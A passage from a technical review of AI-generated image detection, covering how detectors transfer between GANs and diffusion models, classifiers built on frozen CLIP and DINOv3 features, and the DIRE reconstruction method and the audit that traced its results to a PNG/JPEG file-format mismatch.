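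The oracle threshold raised accuracy on latent diffusion images to 74.6% but lowered accuracy on real images to 51.71%, so the classifier would have labeled almost half of the real photographs as generated. Ricker and colleagues got a similar result when they fixed the false-alarm rate at 1%. The released classifier detected 74.3% of images from the five GANs they tested, but only 9.0% from the five diffusion models.

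The reported area under the ROC curve (AUC) for Stable Diffusion 1.5 was 43.7%. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen generated image scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, so a value below 50% means the classifier ranked photographs as slightly more suspicious than generated images. Lowering the threshold could not have helped.

The answer is different for a stronger detector that Gragnaniello and colleagues built in 2021. They modified the ProGAN classifier so that its first layer no longer shrinks the image, which preserves fine detail, and trained it with heavier augmentation. In Corvi and colleagues' 2022 tests, its accuracy on latent diffusion images was only 58.2%, but its AUC was 91.5%. The photographs were JPEGs and the generated images were uncompressed, so the difference in compression could have helped separate them. When the researchers resized and compressed both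 classes, the AUC for latent diffusion fell only slightly, to 89.4%, while accuracy dropped to 52.4%. For DALL-E 2, the AUC fell from 94.9% to 64.4%, so much of the apparent signal had come from either the file format or traces that resizing and compression destroyed.

Corvi and colleagues then averaged the scores of two such detectors, one trained on ProGAN and the other on latent diffusion. They used two real and two generated images from each test generator to rescale the scores so that 0.5 was a better threshold. Mean accuracy rose from 64.5% to 87.8%. Accuracy on GLIDE, which neither detector had been trained on, rose from 52.5% to 89.2%. Accuracy reached only 70.8% on ADM and 66.9% on DALL-E 2, because the combined scores separated their images from real ones less well even before rescaling.

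A misplaced threshold therefore explains much of the loss when the detector already ranks images well, but little of the original classifier's failure on latent diffusion. Even the successful threshold adjustments needed labelled images from the new generator.

### Transfer from diffusion models to GANs

If GAN traces are strong and easy to learn, training on diffusion images might produce a more general detector, because the network would have to find subtler clues. Ricker and colleagues tested this by retraining Wang and colleagues' detector on their own dataset of bedroom images. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a detector trained on all five GANs caught 26.34% of diffusion images on average, while one trained on all five diffusion models caught 94.26% of GAN images. They conclude that detectors fail to transfer between families only "in one direction". In a t-SNE map of the diffusion-trained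 detector's features, GAN and diffusion images lay close together, whereas they were separate in the map for the GAN-trained detector.

Other studies do not support this. Ojha and colleagues trained the same type of network on 400,000 latent diffusion images and 400,000 photographs, and its mean AP on GANs was 60.17. Corvi and colleagues' comparison even suggests the opposite. On resized and compressed images, their detector had an AUC of 89.4% on latent diffusion after training on ProGAN, but only 78.3% on ProGAN after training on latent diffusion. Its accuracy was close to 50% in both cases.

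The choice of training generators may explain the disagreement. Four of the five diffusion models in Ricker and colleagues' training set denoise pixels and leave almost no grid. The other two studies trained only on latent diffusion, whose decoder leaves a grid, so the network could reduce its loss by learning that grid, and learning subtler clues would have reduced it little further.

The bedroom experiment was also unusually narrow, because every real image in training and testing came from the same photo collection. A detector could have scored well on GAN images by learning what those photographs look like and rejecting everything else, without learning anything about what GANs and diffusion models share. The 94.26% result shows that transfer from diffusion to GANs is possible when subject and source match, but it doesn't establish a general rule.

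Whether two generators leave similar traces seems to predict transfer better than whether they belong to the same family. Corvi and colleagues' detector, trained on latent diffusion images, had an AUC of 97.3% on both Taming Transformers and DALL-E Mini, which are autoregressive models with a decoder, but 81.9% on ADM, which is another diffusion model.

Transfer can also fail between successive versions of one product. In *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*, Thakur, Li and Stamp (2026) trained five detectors to separate human artworks from pictures made by an early latent diffusion model and Stable Diffusion 2.1. They tested the detectors on 10,000 pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 10,000 human artworks. The detectors missed 43% to 58% of the generated pictures but wrongly flagged only 0.2% to 8.2% of the human ones. The best detector still had an AUC of 96.6%,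 so much of its loss came from the decision threshold.

All five used frozen features from existing vision models and trained only a single layer for the task. Errors can therefore be one-sided even when the features were never trained to separate real from generated images. Ojha and colleagues had hoped that using such features would prevent this.

### Detectors also learn what real images look like

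The sink account is still common. For example, *AdaptPrompt*, a 2025 detection paper, uses it to explain why GAN-trained detectors fail on diffusion images. But later work contradicts the strict form of the account, in which a classifier learns nothing about real images.

Rajan and Lee (2025), in *Stay-Positive*, took apart the verdicts of a ResNet-50 detector that Corvi and colleagues had trained on latent diffusion images. Its last layer multiplies each feature $h_i$, which is never negative, by a weight $w_i$, and adds a constant $b$. The sum splits into two parts:

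$$p=\sigma\Bigl(\underbrace{\textstyle\sum_{w_i>0}w_ih_i}_{\text{fake score}}+\underbrace{\textstyle\sum_{w_i<0}w_ih_i}_{\text{real score}}+b\Bigr).$$

In a pure sink, the real score would be close to zero for every image, and the constant alone would cause images without the fake pattern to be classified as real. Rajan and Lee measured both scores on two sets of copies of the same 3,000 photographs. One set had passed through the autoencoder of the latent diffusion model, and the other through that of FLUX.1-dev, a newer latent generator whose images the detector often misses. Only the autoencoder differed between the sets.

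The FLUX copies had much lower fake scores, as the sink account predicts. But their real scores were often stronger too, meaning that they contained features the detector associated with photographs. Rajan and Lee suggest that fine detail is one such feature. The older autoencoder keeps only four numbers at each position of its code and blurs small structures such as lettering. FLUX keeps 16 and reproduces small structures better. A detector trained on the older model's output could have learned that crisp detail indicates a photograph, which would become misleading as generators improved.

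Compression can have the same effect. Detectors trained on photographs with traces of WEBP compression became worse at recognising generated images once those were also compressed with WEBP.

To remedy this, Rajan and Lee froze the rest of the network and retrained its last layer with every negative weight set to zero, so that only evidence of generation could affect the score. The detector's AP improved considerably on FLUX and another newer generator, aMUSEd, and did not fall on generators it already handled well. The change deliberately makes the real class a sink, meaning that it receives any image in which the detector finds too little evidence of generation. This suits their stated goal of recognising new members of a known family, but an image from a family with different traces would still pass as real.

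*SimLBR* (2026) does the opposite and makes "fake" the default label for unfamiliar images. During training, it blends a small amount of a generated image into a real one and labels the mixture fake, so the classifier has to draw a tight boundary around real images. Images from an unfamiliar generator are then more likely to fall outside the boundary, but so are real photographs edited or compressed in ways the training set did not include.

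## Classifiers built on frozen features of large vision models

To avoid creating a sink class, Ojha and colleagues took features from a network trained for a different task and left its weights unchanged. They wanted a network that had been trained on a very wide range of images but still captured fine detail. They chose CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet.

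CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers called a feature vector or embedding. Training pulls the vectors of an image and its own caption together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart, so images that people would describe alike end up with similar vectors. This training uses no labels for real and generated pictures. Ojha and colleagues used the image encoder ViT-L/14, a vision transformer. It cuts the picture into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and passes them through a stack of blocks, each of which combines information from all the patches.

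### Nearest neighbours and a linear classifier

The resulting detector, which later papers call UnivFD, has two versions. Both take as input the 768 numbers $\phi_x$ that the encoder's last layer produces for an image $x$, and use the same ProGAN images and photographs as the CNN classifier.

The nearest-neighbour version needs no training. It stores the vectors of the known real images $r_i$ and generated images $f_i$, and gives a new image the label of the closest one:

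$$\mathrm{pred}(x)=\begin{cases}1\ (\text{generated}) & \text{if } \min_i d(\phi_x,\phi_{f_i})<\min_i d(\phi_x,\phi_{r_i}),\\ 0\ (\text{real}) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $d$ is the cosine distance, 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Suppose the store holds only six images, with these invented distances from the new one.

| Stored image | Label | Distance |
|---|---|---|
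| A | generated | 0.22 |
| B | real | 0.27 |
| C | real | 0.29 |
| D | generated | 0.31 |
| E | real | 0.35 |
| F | generated | 0.40 |

The closest generated image is at a distance of 0.22 and the closest real one at 0.27, so the rule classifies the image as "generated". A variant takes a majority vote among the $k$ nearest images. With $k=3$, these are A, B and C, and the result changes to "real". In the actual tests, the choice of $k$ made little difference. Mean accuracy over 19 test sets was 82.30% with one neighbour and 84.25% with nine.

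This rule has no default class. Even when an image lacks ProGAN's pattern, the rule labels it real only if it is closer to some photograph than to any stored ProGAN image.

The linear version trains a single layer, which multiplies each of the 768 numbers by a weight $w_j$, adds the results and a constant $b$, and converts the sum to a probability that the image is generated:

$$p(x)=\sigma\Bigl(b+\sum_{j=1}^{768}w_j\,\phi_{x,j}\Bigr).$$

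Training minimises the same loss as for the CNN classifier, but it can adjust only these weights and the constant.

On unseen diffusion and autoregressive models, the linear version raised mean AP by 19.49 points over the best CNN classifier, from 75.51 to 95.00. Mean accuracy rose by 23.39 points, to about 82%. The nearest-neighbour version gained less in AP (15.07 points) but more in accuracy (25.90 points). The linear version therefore ranked images better but had a less suitable threshold. Training on latent diffusion images instead of ProGAN images also worked, giving a mean AP of 97.32 on GANs.

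The linear version still scored just 57.5% on SAN, whose enlarged photographs differ from real ones only in fine detail. It scored 94.19% on ordinary latent diffusion images but 73.76% when the same model used classifier-free guidance, a common setting that makes pictures follow the prompt more closely. Changing a generator's settings can evidently affect detection as much as switching to a different generator.

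Freezing a network does not ensure good transfer if its pretraining task was too narrow. Ojha and colleagues repeated the test with networks pretrained to name the main object in ImageNet photographs, and these transferred worse than CLIP. The comparison included a ResNet-50 pretrained each way, so architecture cannot explain the whole difference. CLIP was trained on far more varied images, and on captions, which describe more of a picture than a single label does. The experiment does not show which advantage mattered more.

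### Fewer examples and earlier layers

If the features already separate real from generated images, a classifier should need few examples. Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Raising the Bar of AI-generated Image Detection with CLIP* with as few as ten photographs and ten generated images. They used each photograph's caption as the prompt for its matching generated image, so that the classifier would not learn to separate the two classes by subject matter. They took features from CLIP's next-to-last layer and fitted a linear support vector machine, which places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of either class.

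With only ten pairs, AUC was above 85% for both GANs and diffusion models, though lower for commercial tools. More pairs improved the ranking but often moved the best threshold further from 0.5, so accuracy on unseen generators sometimes fell. Ten pairs were too few for images that had been cropped, resized and compressed, as happens on social networks.

The choice of examples mattered a great deal. The table gives AUC for four combinations of photographs and generator, with no compression or resizing added in training. COCO contains varied everyday scenes, while LSUN supplied the photographs used to train ProGAN.

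| Photographs and generator | GANs | Diffusion models | Commercial tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, latent diffusion | 92.4 | 92.6 | 80.5 |
| COCO, ProGAN | 93.6 | 90.0 | 65.6 |
| LSUN, latent diffusion | 88.7 | 82.7 | 65.6 |
| LSUN, ProGAN | 94.1 | 79.2 | 44.7 |

On commercial tools, replacing only the photographs changed AUC by 15 to 21 points. A detector built on frozen features still depends on its training data, because that data determines which differences the classifier on top uses.

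Koutlis and Papadopoulos (2024), in *Leveraging Representations from Intermediate Encoder-blocks for Synthetic Image Detection*, argued that CLIP's last layer mostly describes what a picture shows, and that earlier blocks preserve more of the fine detail. Their detector, RINE, collects a summary vector from every block of the frozen encoder and passes each through a small trained network. It then combines the $n$ results separately for each feature $k$:

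$$\tilde z_k=\sum_{l=1}^{n}\frac{e^{\alpha_{lk}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{\alpha_{jk}}}\,z_{lk}.$$

Here $z_{lk}$ is feature $k$ from block $l$, and the trained numbers $\alpha_{lk}$ determine what fraction each block contributes. For each feature, the fractions add up to 1 across blocks. This weighting lets the detector use early blocks for texture and late ones for content.

RINE was trained for about eight minutes on four ProGAN categories. Its mean accuracy over 20 test sets was 10.6 points higher than the 80.9% of UnivFD, the best earlier detector in the comparison. Its largest gain over the best earlier result on a single set was 16.9 points, on SAN. This supports the claim that the last layer discards useful fine detail.

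### Training part of the network

Yan and colleagues looked for a way to adapt CLIP without damaging what it had learned. Their method, Effort, splits a weight matrix $W$ of size $n$ by $n$ by singular value decomposition:

$$W=U\Sigma V^\top=\underbrace{U_r\Sigma_rV_r^\top}_{\text{frozen}}+\underbrace{U_{n-r}\Sigma_{n-r}V_{n-r}^\top}_{\text{trained}}.$$

The decomposition finds perpendicular directions in the layer's input and measures how much the matrix scales each one. If a 2-by-2 matrix scaled one direction by 3 and the other by 0.1, Effort would freeze the first and train the second. Two penalties keep the directions perpendicular and the overall size of the matrix unchanged. The best version trained one direction in each matrix and froze the rest.

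When trained on ProGAN, Effort averaged 95.19% accuracy on the 19 test sets, compared with 81.38% for UnivFD's linear version. LoRA, a standard method that adds small trainable matrices to a frozen network, reached at most 93.53%, so most of the gain does not depend on strictly separating the directions. Training all of CLIP gave 86.22%, which is better than the linear version and far above the 60.57% that Ojha and colleagues found for a fully trained CLIP on the same sets. The difference between the two CLIP results probably comes from the training settings, and it weakens the claim that full training must ruin transfer.

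### From CLIP to DINOv3

Many recent detectors use the DINO encoders, which learn from images without captions or labels. Training rewards the network for producing consistent features from differently altered versions of the same picture. DINOv2 learned from 142 million pictures, according to Goria and Negri's *The Generalization Gap in Synthetic Image Detection*. DINOv2's successor, DINOv3, transfers well even with few examples. *Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3* (2025) used 1,000 generated images to select the most informative patches from the frozen encoder's output, and reached 87.5% accuracy on So-Fake-OOD, which tests detectors on unseen generators.

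*Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues, 2026) compared frozen encoders using the same kind of classifier. On five unseen generators, the mean AUC was 88.1% for CLIP, 94.7% for DINOv2 and 98.8% for DINOv3. The DINO models learn without captions, but that alone is not sufficient, since the video encoder V-JEPA 2 also learns without captions and reached only 69.1%.

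Their own detector, FOX, adapts DINOv3 briefly with LoRA and saves copies of the model during training. All the copies scored about 99.9% on held-out images from the training source, so that score could not show which would work best on unseen generators. The copy chosen by that score reached 95.0% on the five unseen generators, worse than frozen DINOv3, while the copy chosen by its performance on Chameleon, a labelled collection from a different source, reached 99.7%. On a wider test of 14 unseen generators, FOX averaged 97.4%, compared with 93.7% for the next best detector.

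FOX then freezes the detector and trains a separate network to map its features into the embedding space of a text encoder. A small vision-language model uses the mapped features to write an explanation of the verdict. Because the detector is frozen, learning to write explanations cannot change its verdicts, whereas training both tasks together lowered the mean AUC to 93.4%. The training target for the explanations was a set of written descriptions of visible flaws, but the detector may have relied on something else, so the explanations are not a record of how it reached its verdict.

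Vision-language encoders may be more useful for detection than their scores with ordinary linear classifiers suggest. *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) found that the encoder PE scored below DINOv3 with such a classifier, although PE's features separated neighbouring real and generated images more clearly. To address this, the paper starts the classifier's two sets of weights from text embeddings that describe real and AI-generated images, instead of random numbers.

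Another limitation is that these encoders usually receive a shrunken copy of the image, which loses fine texture. In *Low, High, and Semantic-Level Vision-Language Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a branch that examines full-resolution patches, along with a written caption of the image. Their detector's lowest accuracy on any of ten unseen generators was 85.33%, compared with 70.33% for the best earlier method.

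### Whether the features respond to content or style

CLIP learned to match pictures with descriptions, so a classifier built on it might respond to a picture's subject or style instead of traces of generation. It would then fail on generated images with a different subject or style. Willi, Mathys and Graber (2026) provide the most direct evidence for this in *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP*. They used four recent diffusion models to recreate real photographs from detailed descriptions, then trained a linear classifier on CLIP features to separate the recreations from the photographs.

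To find out what the scores reflected, they wrote 168 pairs of opposite descriptions, such as "sharp detail" and "blurry detail". Subtracting one text embedding from the other gives a direction in CLIP's space, and an image's position along that direction measures the quality described. They correlated these measurements with the detector's score, separately for real and generated images. The "generated" score tended to be higher for images with clean framing, clean low-light rendering or high clarity, and lower for images with the texture of instant film, a documentary look or legible text.

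The strongest correlation was only 0.33, and correlations cannot show that the detector relied on a given quality. But a classifier given only the 168 measurements reached an AUC of 83.4%, compared with 92.1% for the full detector, so a polished look was a usable clue in this dataset. It did not help on older GAN images, where the detector's mean AP fell from 92 to 42. This is below chance, and the detector tended to rank photographs as more likely to be generated than the images that actually were.

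In *When Semantics Regulate*, Chu, You and colleagues (2025) trained parts of CLIP on Stable Diffusion images whose patches had been randomly shuffled, which destroys the scene but keeps local texture. When they trained the deeper blocks, shuffling raised accuracy on dissimilar generators from 68% to 84%. Ordinary training had apparently made the detector rely on the scenes in the training set. However, this CLIP was adapted, and a frozen one has less freedom to memorise scenes.

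Some researchers have tried to remove content from the features. *Decoupling Semantics and Fingerprints* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) splits each feature vector into general traces of generation, traces of a particular generator, and leftover content. During training, the method replaces the last two parts with those of another image and penalises the detector if its prediction changes.

The main reply to the objection is that frozen features can detect generation even when the content stays the same. Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026), in *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, took 1,000 photographs, added noise to each with a diffusion model run in reverse, and let the model remove it again. With moderate noise, the copy shows almost exactly the same scene. As the noise increased, the average score of a detector built on frozen features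 passed 0.5, the threshold for "generated", well before the copies visibly differed from the originals.

They also mixed pairs of photographs and copies, taking the coarse patterns from one and the fine detail from the other. The verdict mostly matched whichever image supplied the coarse patterns. Passing photographs through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder alone lowered accuracy on real images only from 97.9% to 95.5%. These detectors therefore seem to pick up something that denoising leaves in the broader structure of an image, which would explain why they withstand compression and resizing better than detectors that depend on fine traces. The same kind of classifier, using the largest DINOv3 and trained only on Stable Diffusion 1.4, averaged an AUC of 98.8% over ten diffusion-based and commercial generators, including Stable Diffusion 1.4.

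The experiment makes it unlikely that these detectors succeed by recognizing subject matter, but they may still rely on style. A regenerated copy keeps the scene, but its contrast, tone or smoothness may shift slightly, and such shifts would appear in the coarse patterns. "Clean low-light rendering" could describe a similar change. Willi and colleagues also studied the original CLIP, whereas the mixing experiment used DINOv3 and a newer relative of CLIP. If part of the signal is a polished look, users could weaken it by asking a generator for a grainy, badly lit snapshot.

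## DIRE: reconstructing an image with a diffusion model

The classifiers described so far take an image, or features computed from it, and learn to distinguish real images from generated ones. DIRE, introduced in 2023 by Wang and colleagues (a different team from the one behind the 2019 ProGAN classifier), adds a step before the classifier. A diffusion model reproduces the image, and the classifier receives only the difference between the original and the copy. In the team's own tests, the method seemed to solve the transfer problem almost completely, but a later audit traced those results to how the program had saved its files.

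### The argument

The case for DIRE rests on three premises:

1. A diffusion model rebuilds its own images accurately.
2. It rebuilds real photographs less accurately.
3. The gap persists when a different generator made the image, so a single diffusion model can help detect the output of many.

Wang and colleagues argue that a diffusion model's copy of an image always falls within the range of images the model tends to produce. An image made by the same model is already in that range, so its copy can be almost identical. A photograph comes from a different distribution, so its copy is a similar image that the model could have produced, and the difference should be noticeable.

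This reasoning does not guarantee that the model will also rebuild another generator's images well. A picture from Stable Diffusion lies outside the range of a model trained on bedroom photographs, much as a real picture does. For the method to transfer, generated images have to be closer to one another than to photographs, at least in how the diffusion model reproduces them. Wang and colleagues relied on experiments to show this.

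### From image to noise and back

A diffusion model normally starts from random noise, which would produce an image unrelated to the one DIRE needs to reconstruct. DIRE therefore first searches for the noise from which the model would have produced that image, a procedure called inversion.

Inversion depends on a sampling method known as DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models). A noisy image $x_t$ is a mixture of the clean image $x_0$ and random noise $\epsilon$,

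$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\alpha_t$ is a preset number that falls from almost 1 at the first noise level to almost 0 at the last. Given $x_t$, the network estimates the noise as $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$, or $e_t$ for short. DDIM uses this estimate to work out what the clean image would be,

$$c_t=\bigl(x_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,e_t\bigr)\big/\sqrt{\alpha_t},$$

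then mixes the same estimated noise back in at the next lower level:

$$x_{t-1}=\sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\;e_t+\sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\;c_t.$$

Many other samplers add fresh random noise at every step. This version of DDIM adds none, so the same starting noise always leads to the same image, and it makes sense to run the process in the opposite direction. The inversion step is simplest to write with the rescaled image $u_t=x_t/\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ and the ratio of noise to image, $s_t=\sqrt{(1-\alpha_t)/\alpha_t}$:

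$$u_{t+1}=u_t+(s_{t+1}-s_t)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t).$$

The bracketed term is the increase in that ratio between the two levels. Each step adds the estimated noise multiplied by this increase, until almost nothing of the picture is visible.

Visiting every noise level would be slow, so DIRE uses only 20 of them, with 20 steps out to noise and 20 steps back. If $I$ stands for the whole inversion and $R$ for the whole reconstruction, the result is

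$$\mathrm{DIRE}(x)=\lvert x-R(I(x))\rvert,$$

computed separately for every pixel and colour channel. The diffusion model in most of the experiments was a version of ADM trained on LSUN's bedroom photographs. Its weights stay fixed throughout.

The output is a picture, mostly dark, with brighter spots where the copy is less accurate. Wang and colleagues saved these difference images as ordinary image files and trained a ResNet-50 on them to classify the original images as real or generated. Training used random crops of 224 by 224 pixels and a standard two-class loss. The classifier can therefore use the pattern of the errors as well as their size.

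An invented example with four grey pixels, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, shows the calculation.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 120 | 64 | 200 | 33 | |
| Its reconstruction | 112 | 70 | 189 | 40 | |
| DIRE | 8 | 6 | 11 | 7 | 8 |
| Generated image | 118 | 66 | 197 | 35 | |
| Its reconstruction | 117 | 68 | 196 | 35 | |
| DIRE | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

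The photograph's signed errors are 8, −6, 11 and −7, which average 1.5 because they partly cancel. Taking absolute values keeps the full size of each error. If the premises hold, photographs produce brighter difference images than generated pictures, and a classifier should be able to learn this difference from one generator's images and apply it to those from other generators.

### Why generated images also have some error

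In the example, even the generated image does not come back unchanged. Inversion is only approximate, and a single step is enough to show why. The inversion step adds $(s_{t+1}-s_t)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$ to $u_t$. The denoising step back subtracts $(s_{t+1}-s_t)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_{t+1},t+1)$. After one step out and one step back, the rescaled image is off by

$$(s_{t+1}-s_t)\,\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\epsilon_\theta(x_{t+1},t+1)\bigr].$$

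The error is zero only if the network gives the same noise estimate at both ends of the step. Suppose $\alpha$ falls from 0.8 to 0.5, so $s$ rises from 0.5 to 1, and a pixel has $u_t=0.40$. If the network estimates the noise at 0.30, inversion moves the pixel to $0.40+0.5\times0.30=0.55$. If the estimate at the noisier level is 0.34, the step back gives $0.55-0.5\times0.34=0.38$, which is 0.02 below the starting value. This happens regardless of where the image came from. The error usually grows with longer steps, because the two estimates can differ more. With 20 steps instead of 1,000, each step spans about 50 noise levels.

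Small errors in the recovered noise can also become large errors in the reconstructed image. *Instability in Diffusion ODEs* (2025) showed that this happens where the path between noise and image is unstable. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the images with the most unstable paths tended to have the largest reconstruction errors.

Inexact inversion matters more as generators improve. Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images*, describe reconstruction as moving the image $x$ to the closest image the model can produce, $\Pi(x)$, and then adding an unwanted disturbance $\delta(x)$. One of the model's own images is already a possible output, so $\Pi(x)=x$ and the two errors are

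$$\Delta_{\text{generated}}=\lvert\delta(x)\rvert,\qquad \Delta_{\text{real}}=\lvert x-\Pi(x)-\delta(x)\rvert.$$

If photographs typically lie 8 brightness levels from anything the model can produce and the disturbance is about 1 level, the two kinds of image are easy to separate. A better model can come closer to real photographs. If it reduced that distance from 8 levels to half a level, the disturbance would account for most of both errors, making them similar. The second premise could therefore become less true as the diffusion model used for reconstruction improves.

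### The results of 2023

To test the method, Wang and colleagues assembled a dataset called DiffusionForensics. The main part of the first version contained bedroom photographs from LSUN and bedroom pictures from eight diffusion models. Four of these (ADM, DDPM, iDDPM and PNDM) generate bedrooms without a prompt. The other four (latent diffusion, Stable Diffusion 1 and 2, and VQ-Diffusion) received the prompt "A photo of bedroom". A smaller part paired ImageNet photographs with pictures from ADM and Stable Diffusion 1. The dataset includes each image with its reconstruction and difference image, so other researchers can test a classifier without running a diffusion model.

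The conference version by Wang and colleagues added celebrity faces and three more generators of bedroom images: DeepFloyd IF, DALL-E 2 and Midjourney. The samples from commercial tools were small, with 500 images from DALL-E 2 and 100 from Midjourney.

The classifiers were trained on 40,000 real and 40,000 generated images of bedrooms, and all the generated images came from one generator. The table gives mean accuracy at a threshold of 0.5.

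| Classifier input | Training generator | Eight diffusion models | Eleven diffusion models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference image | ADM | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Difference image | PNDM | 98.7 | 99.0 |
| Difference image | iDDPM | 98.6 | 98.9 |
| Difference image | StyleGAN | 97.9 | 98.5 |
| Image itself | ADM | 86.5 | 88.5 |

The last row is the ProGAN recipe retrained on ADM bedrooms, and DIRE scored more than 11 points higher. The conference version also reported at least 99.8% accuracy on bedrooms from four GANs, even though the classifier was trained only on ADM. On ImageNet pictures, whose subjects were also new to it, the same classifier reached 98.4% for ADM and 97.2% for Stable Diffusion 1.

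Blurring and JPEG compression seemed to make no difference to DIRE. Its AP stayed at 100 when Wang and colleagues blurred the test images or compressed them as JPEGs at quality 65 and 30. JPEG compression greatly worsened the performance of the classifier that worked on the images themselves.

The argument behind DIRE doesn't easily explain the StyleGAN row. There is no obvious reason for a diffusion model to reconstruct a GAN's images as accurately as its own, yet a classifier trained on the reconstruction errors of GAN images recognised diffusion images almost perfectly. Wang and colleagues suggested that DIRE might also capture properties of other kinds of generator.

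### The file-format audit

The problem came to light when Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer (2024) compared DIRE with *AEROBLADE*, their detector that reconstructs images through an autoencoder alone. They ran the official DIRE code and checkpoint on 1,000 photographs and 1,000 images from each of seven latent diffusion generators, including Stable Diffusion 1.5, on which DIRE's developers had reported good results. AP ranged from 45.7 to 51.3, no better than random ranking. With the threshold set to flag 5% of the photographs, DIRE detected none of the generated images, to the precision reported. At its normal threshold, it labelled almost every image as generated, including the photographs.

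The supplement to *AEROBLADE* describes the search for the cause, which found that the published dataset stored the difference images of generated pictures as PNG files and those of real photographs as JPEG files at quality 95. The script that computes DIRE probably caused this mismatch by giving each difference image the file extension of its original picture. LSUN supplies its photographs only as JPEGs, the generated pictures were PNGs, and the image library compressed each output according to its extension.

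The problem came from compressing the difference images of only one class, on top of the compression already in the original photographs, which Wang and colleagues could not have avoided. A difference image contains mostly small values and fine texture, which JPEG rounds away. In the four-pixel example, it might turn the differences 1, 2, 1, 0 into 1, 1, 1, 1. A classifier that learns to detect this smoothing can separate the two classes without using the reconstruction error.

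In the first experiment, Ricker and colleagues used the released classifiers and test data. The only change they made was to convert the difference images of the generated pictures to JPEG at quality 95, to match those of the real photographs. They could not do the reverse because the dataset did not contain uncompressed difference images for the photographs.

| Training images | Test images | Accuracy, original formats | Accuracy, all JPEG | AP, all JPEG |
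|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADM bedrooms | ADM bedrooms | 100 | 50.1 | 66 |
| PNDM bedrooms | ADM bedrooms | 100 | 50.0 | 66 |
| iDDPM bedrooms | ADM bedrooms | 99.6 | 50.2 | 67 |
| ADM ImageNet | ADM ImageNet | 99.9 | 50.0 | 67 |
| ADM bedrooms | ADM ImageNet | 99.8 | 50.0 | 52 |

The audit reproduced the published results when the images kept their original formats, but when all of them were JPEGs, accuracy fell to chance and the classifiers labelled almost every image real. Judging by the overall figures, no classifier detected more than about 0.5% of the generated images, even those from the generator it had been trained on.

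The conversion may have destroyed genuine evidence along with the format clue, since JPEG removes fine differences. The second experiment addresses this possibility by using only generated images. Ricker and colleagues split the difference images of 1,000 ADM-generated bedrooms into two sets of 500 and falsely labelled the first set real. When both sets were PNGs, three released classifiers classified nearly all the images as generated, so their accuracy against these labels was about 50%. Ricker and colleagues then saved the first set as JPEGs at quality 95. The classifiers now classified that set as real and the other as generated, and their accuracy against the same false labels rose to between 99.7% and 99.9%. Both sets came from the same generator, so only the format could have separated them.

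The format clue also made DIRE mistake real photographs for generated images. When Ricker and colleagues compared DIRE with their own detector, they computed all the difference images without compression, and DIRE labelled the photographs as generated. It classified images with lossless difference images as fake and those with compressed ones as real, even when the opposite was true.

This would also explain the StyleGAN result. If the classifier learned to detect the absence of JPEG compression, it would not matter which generator supplied the training images, as long as all the fakes were PNGs. The audit did not include the StyleGAN classifier, so this remains an inference. The reported resistance to JPEG is harder to explain, because lightly compressing the difference images made the released classifiers miss every fake. The two findings are compatible if the robustness test compressed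 the original pictures before reconstruction and then saved the difference images in the same formats as before.

*RA-Det* (2026) also attributes much of DIRE's success to file format, since the generated images were PNGs and the photographs were JPEGs. It adds that the generated images often had a fixed size, while the photographs varied in size.

Wang, Bao and colleagues (2023) do not appear to have published a reply. As of May 2024, their code page did not mention the problem, and its latest news was the release of the code and dataset in August 2023.

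### What the audit leaves open

The audit removes the published evidence for DIRE, including the comparisons between design choices. For example, Wang and colleagues found that on Stable Diffusion 1, taking absolute values raised accuracy from 87.0% to 99.7%, and 20 steps worked much better than 5. These results come from the same data, so they may reflect how visible the compression was under each design rather than how useful the reconstruction error was.

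The format problem leaves open whether DIRE's premises are correct. File format alone brought the released classifiers' training loss close to zero, so they did not have to learn anything about reconstruction quality. The GAN pattern had much the same effect on the ProGAN classifier. A classifier trained on files in a consistent format might have found a real signal in the same difference images.

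The AP of 66 or 67 in four of the five all-JPEG tests suggests that the scores still contained some information, but it could have come from an earlier difference in compression. The original photographs had been JPEG-compressed before the diffusion model received them, and the generated pictures had not.

Direct measurements partly support the premises. Kang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Aware Reconstruction Error for Detecting AI-Generated Images*, rebuilt images with Stable Diffusion 1 and measured how far each copy was from its original using LPIPS, a distance based on a neural network's internal features. They used GenImage, a test collection that combines ImageNet photographs with pictures from eight generators. On average, the photographs changed more than the generated pictures for every generator, although the gap was fairly small. Individual images often did not follow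 this pattern. In examples from ADM and BigGAN, the generated pictures had much larger pixel errors than the photographs, the opposite of what DIRE assumes.

GenImage also has a format difference, since its photographs come from JPEG sources and its generated images are PNGs. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) removed this difference by re-encoding all the images at the same JPEG quality, then tested scores based on reconstruction error without a trained classifier. These scores still separated GLIDE's images from photographs best and those of the diffusion model VQDM worst. File formats therefore don't fully explain the differences between generators, and the gap that DIRE depends on varies greatly between them.

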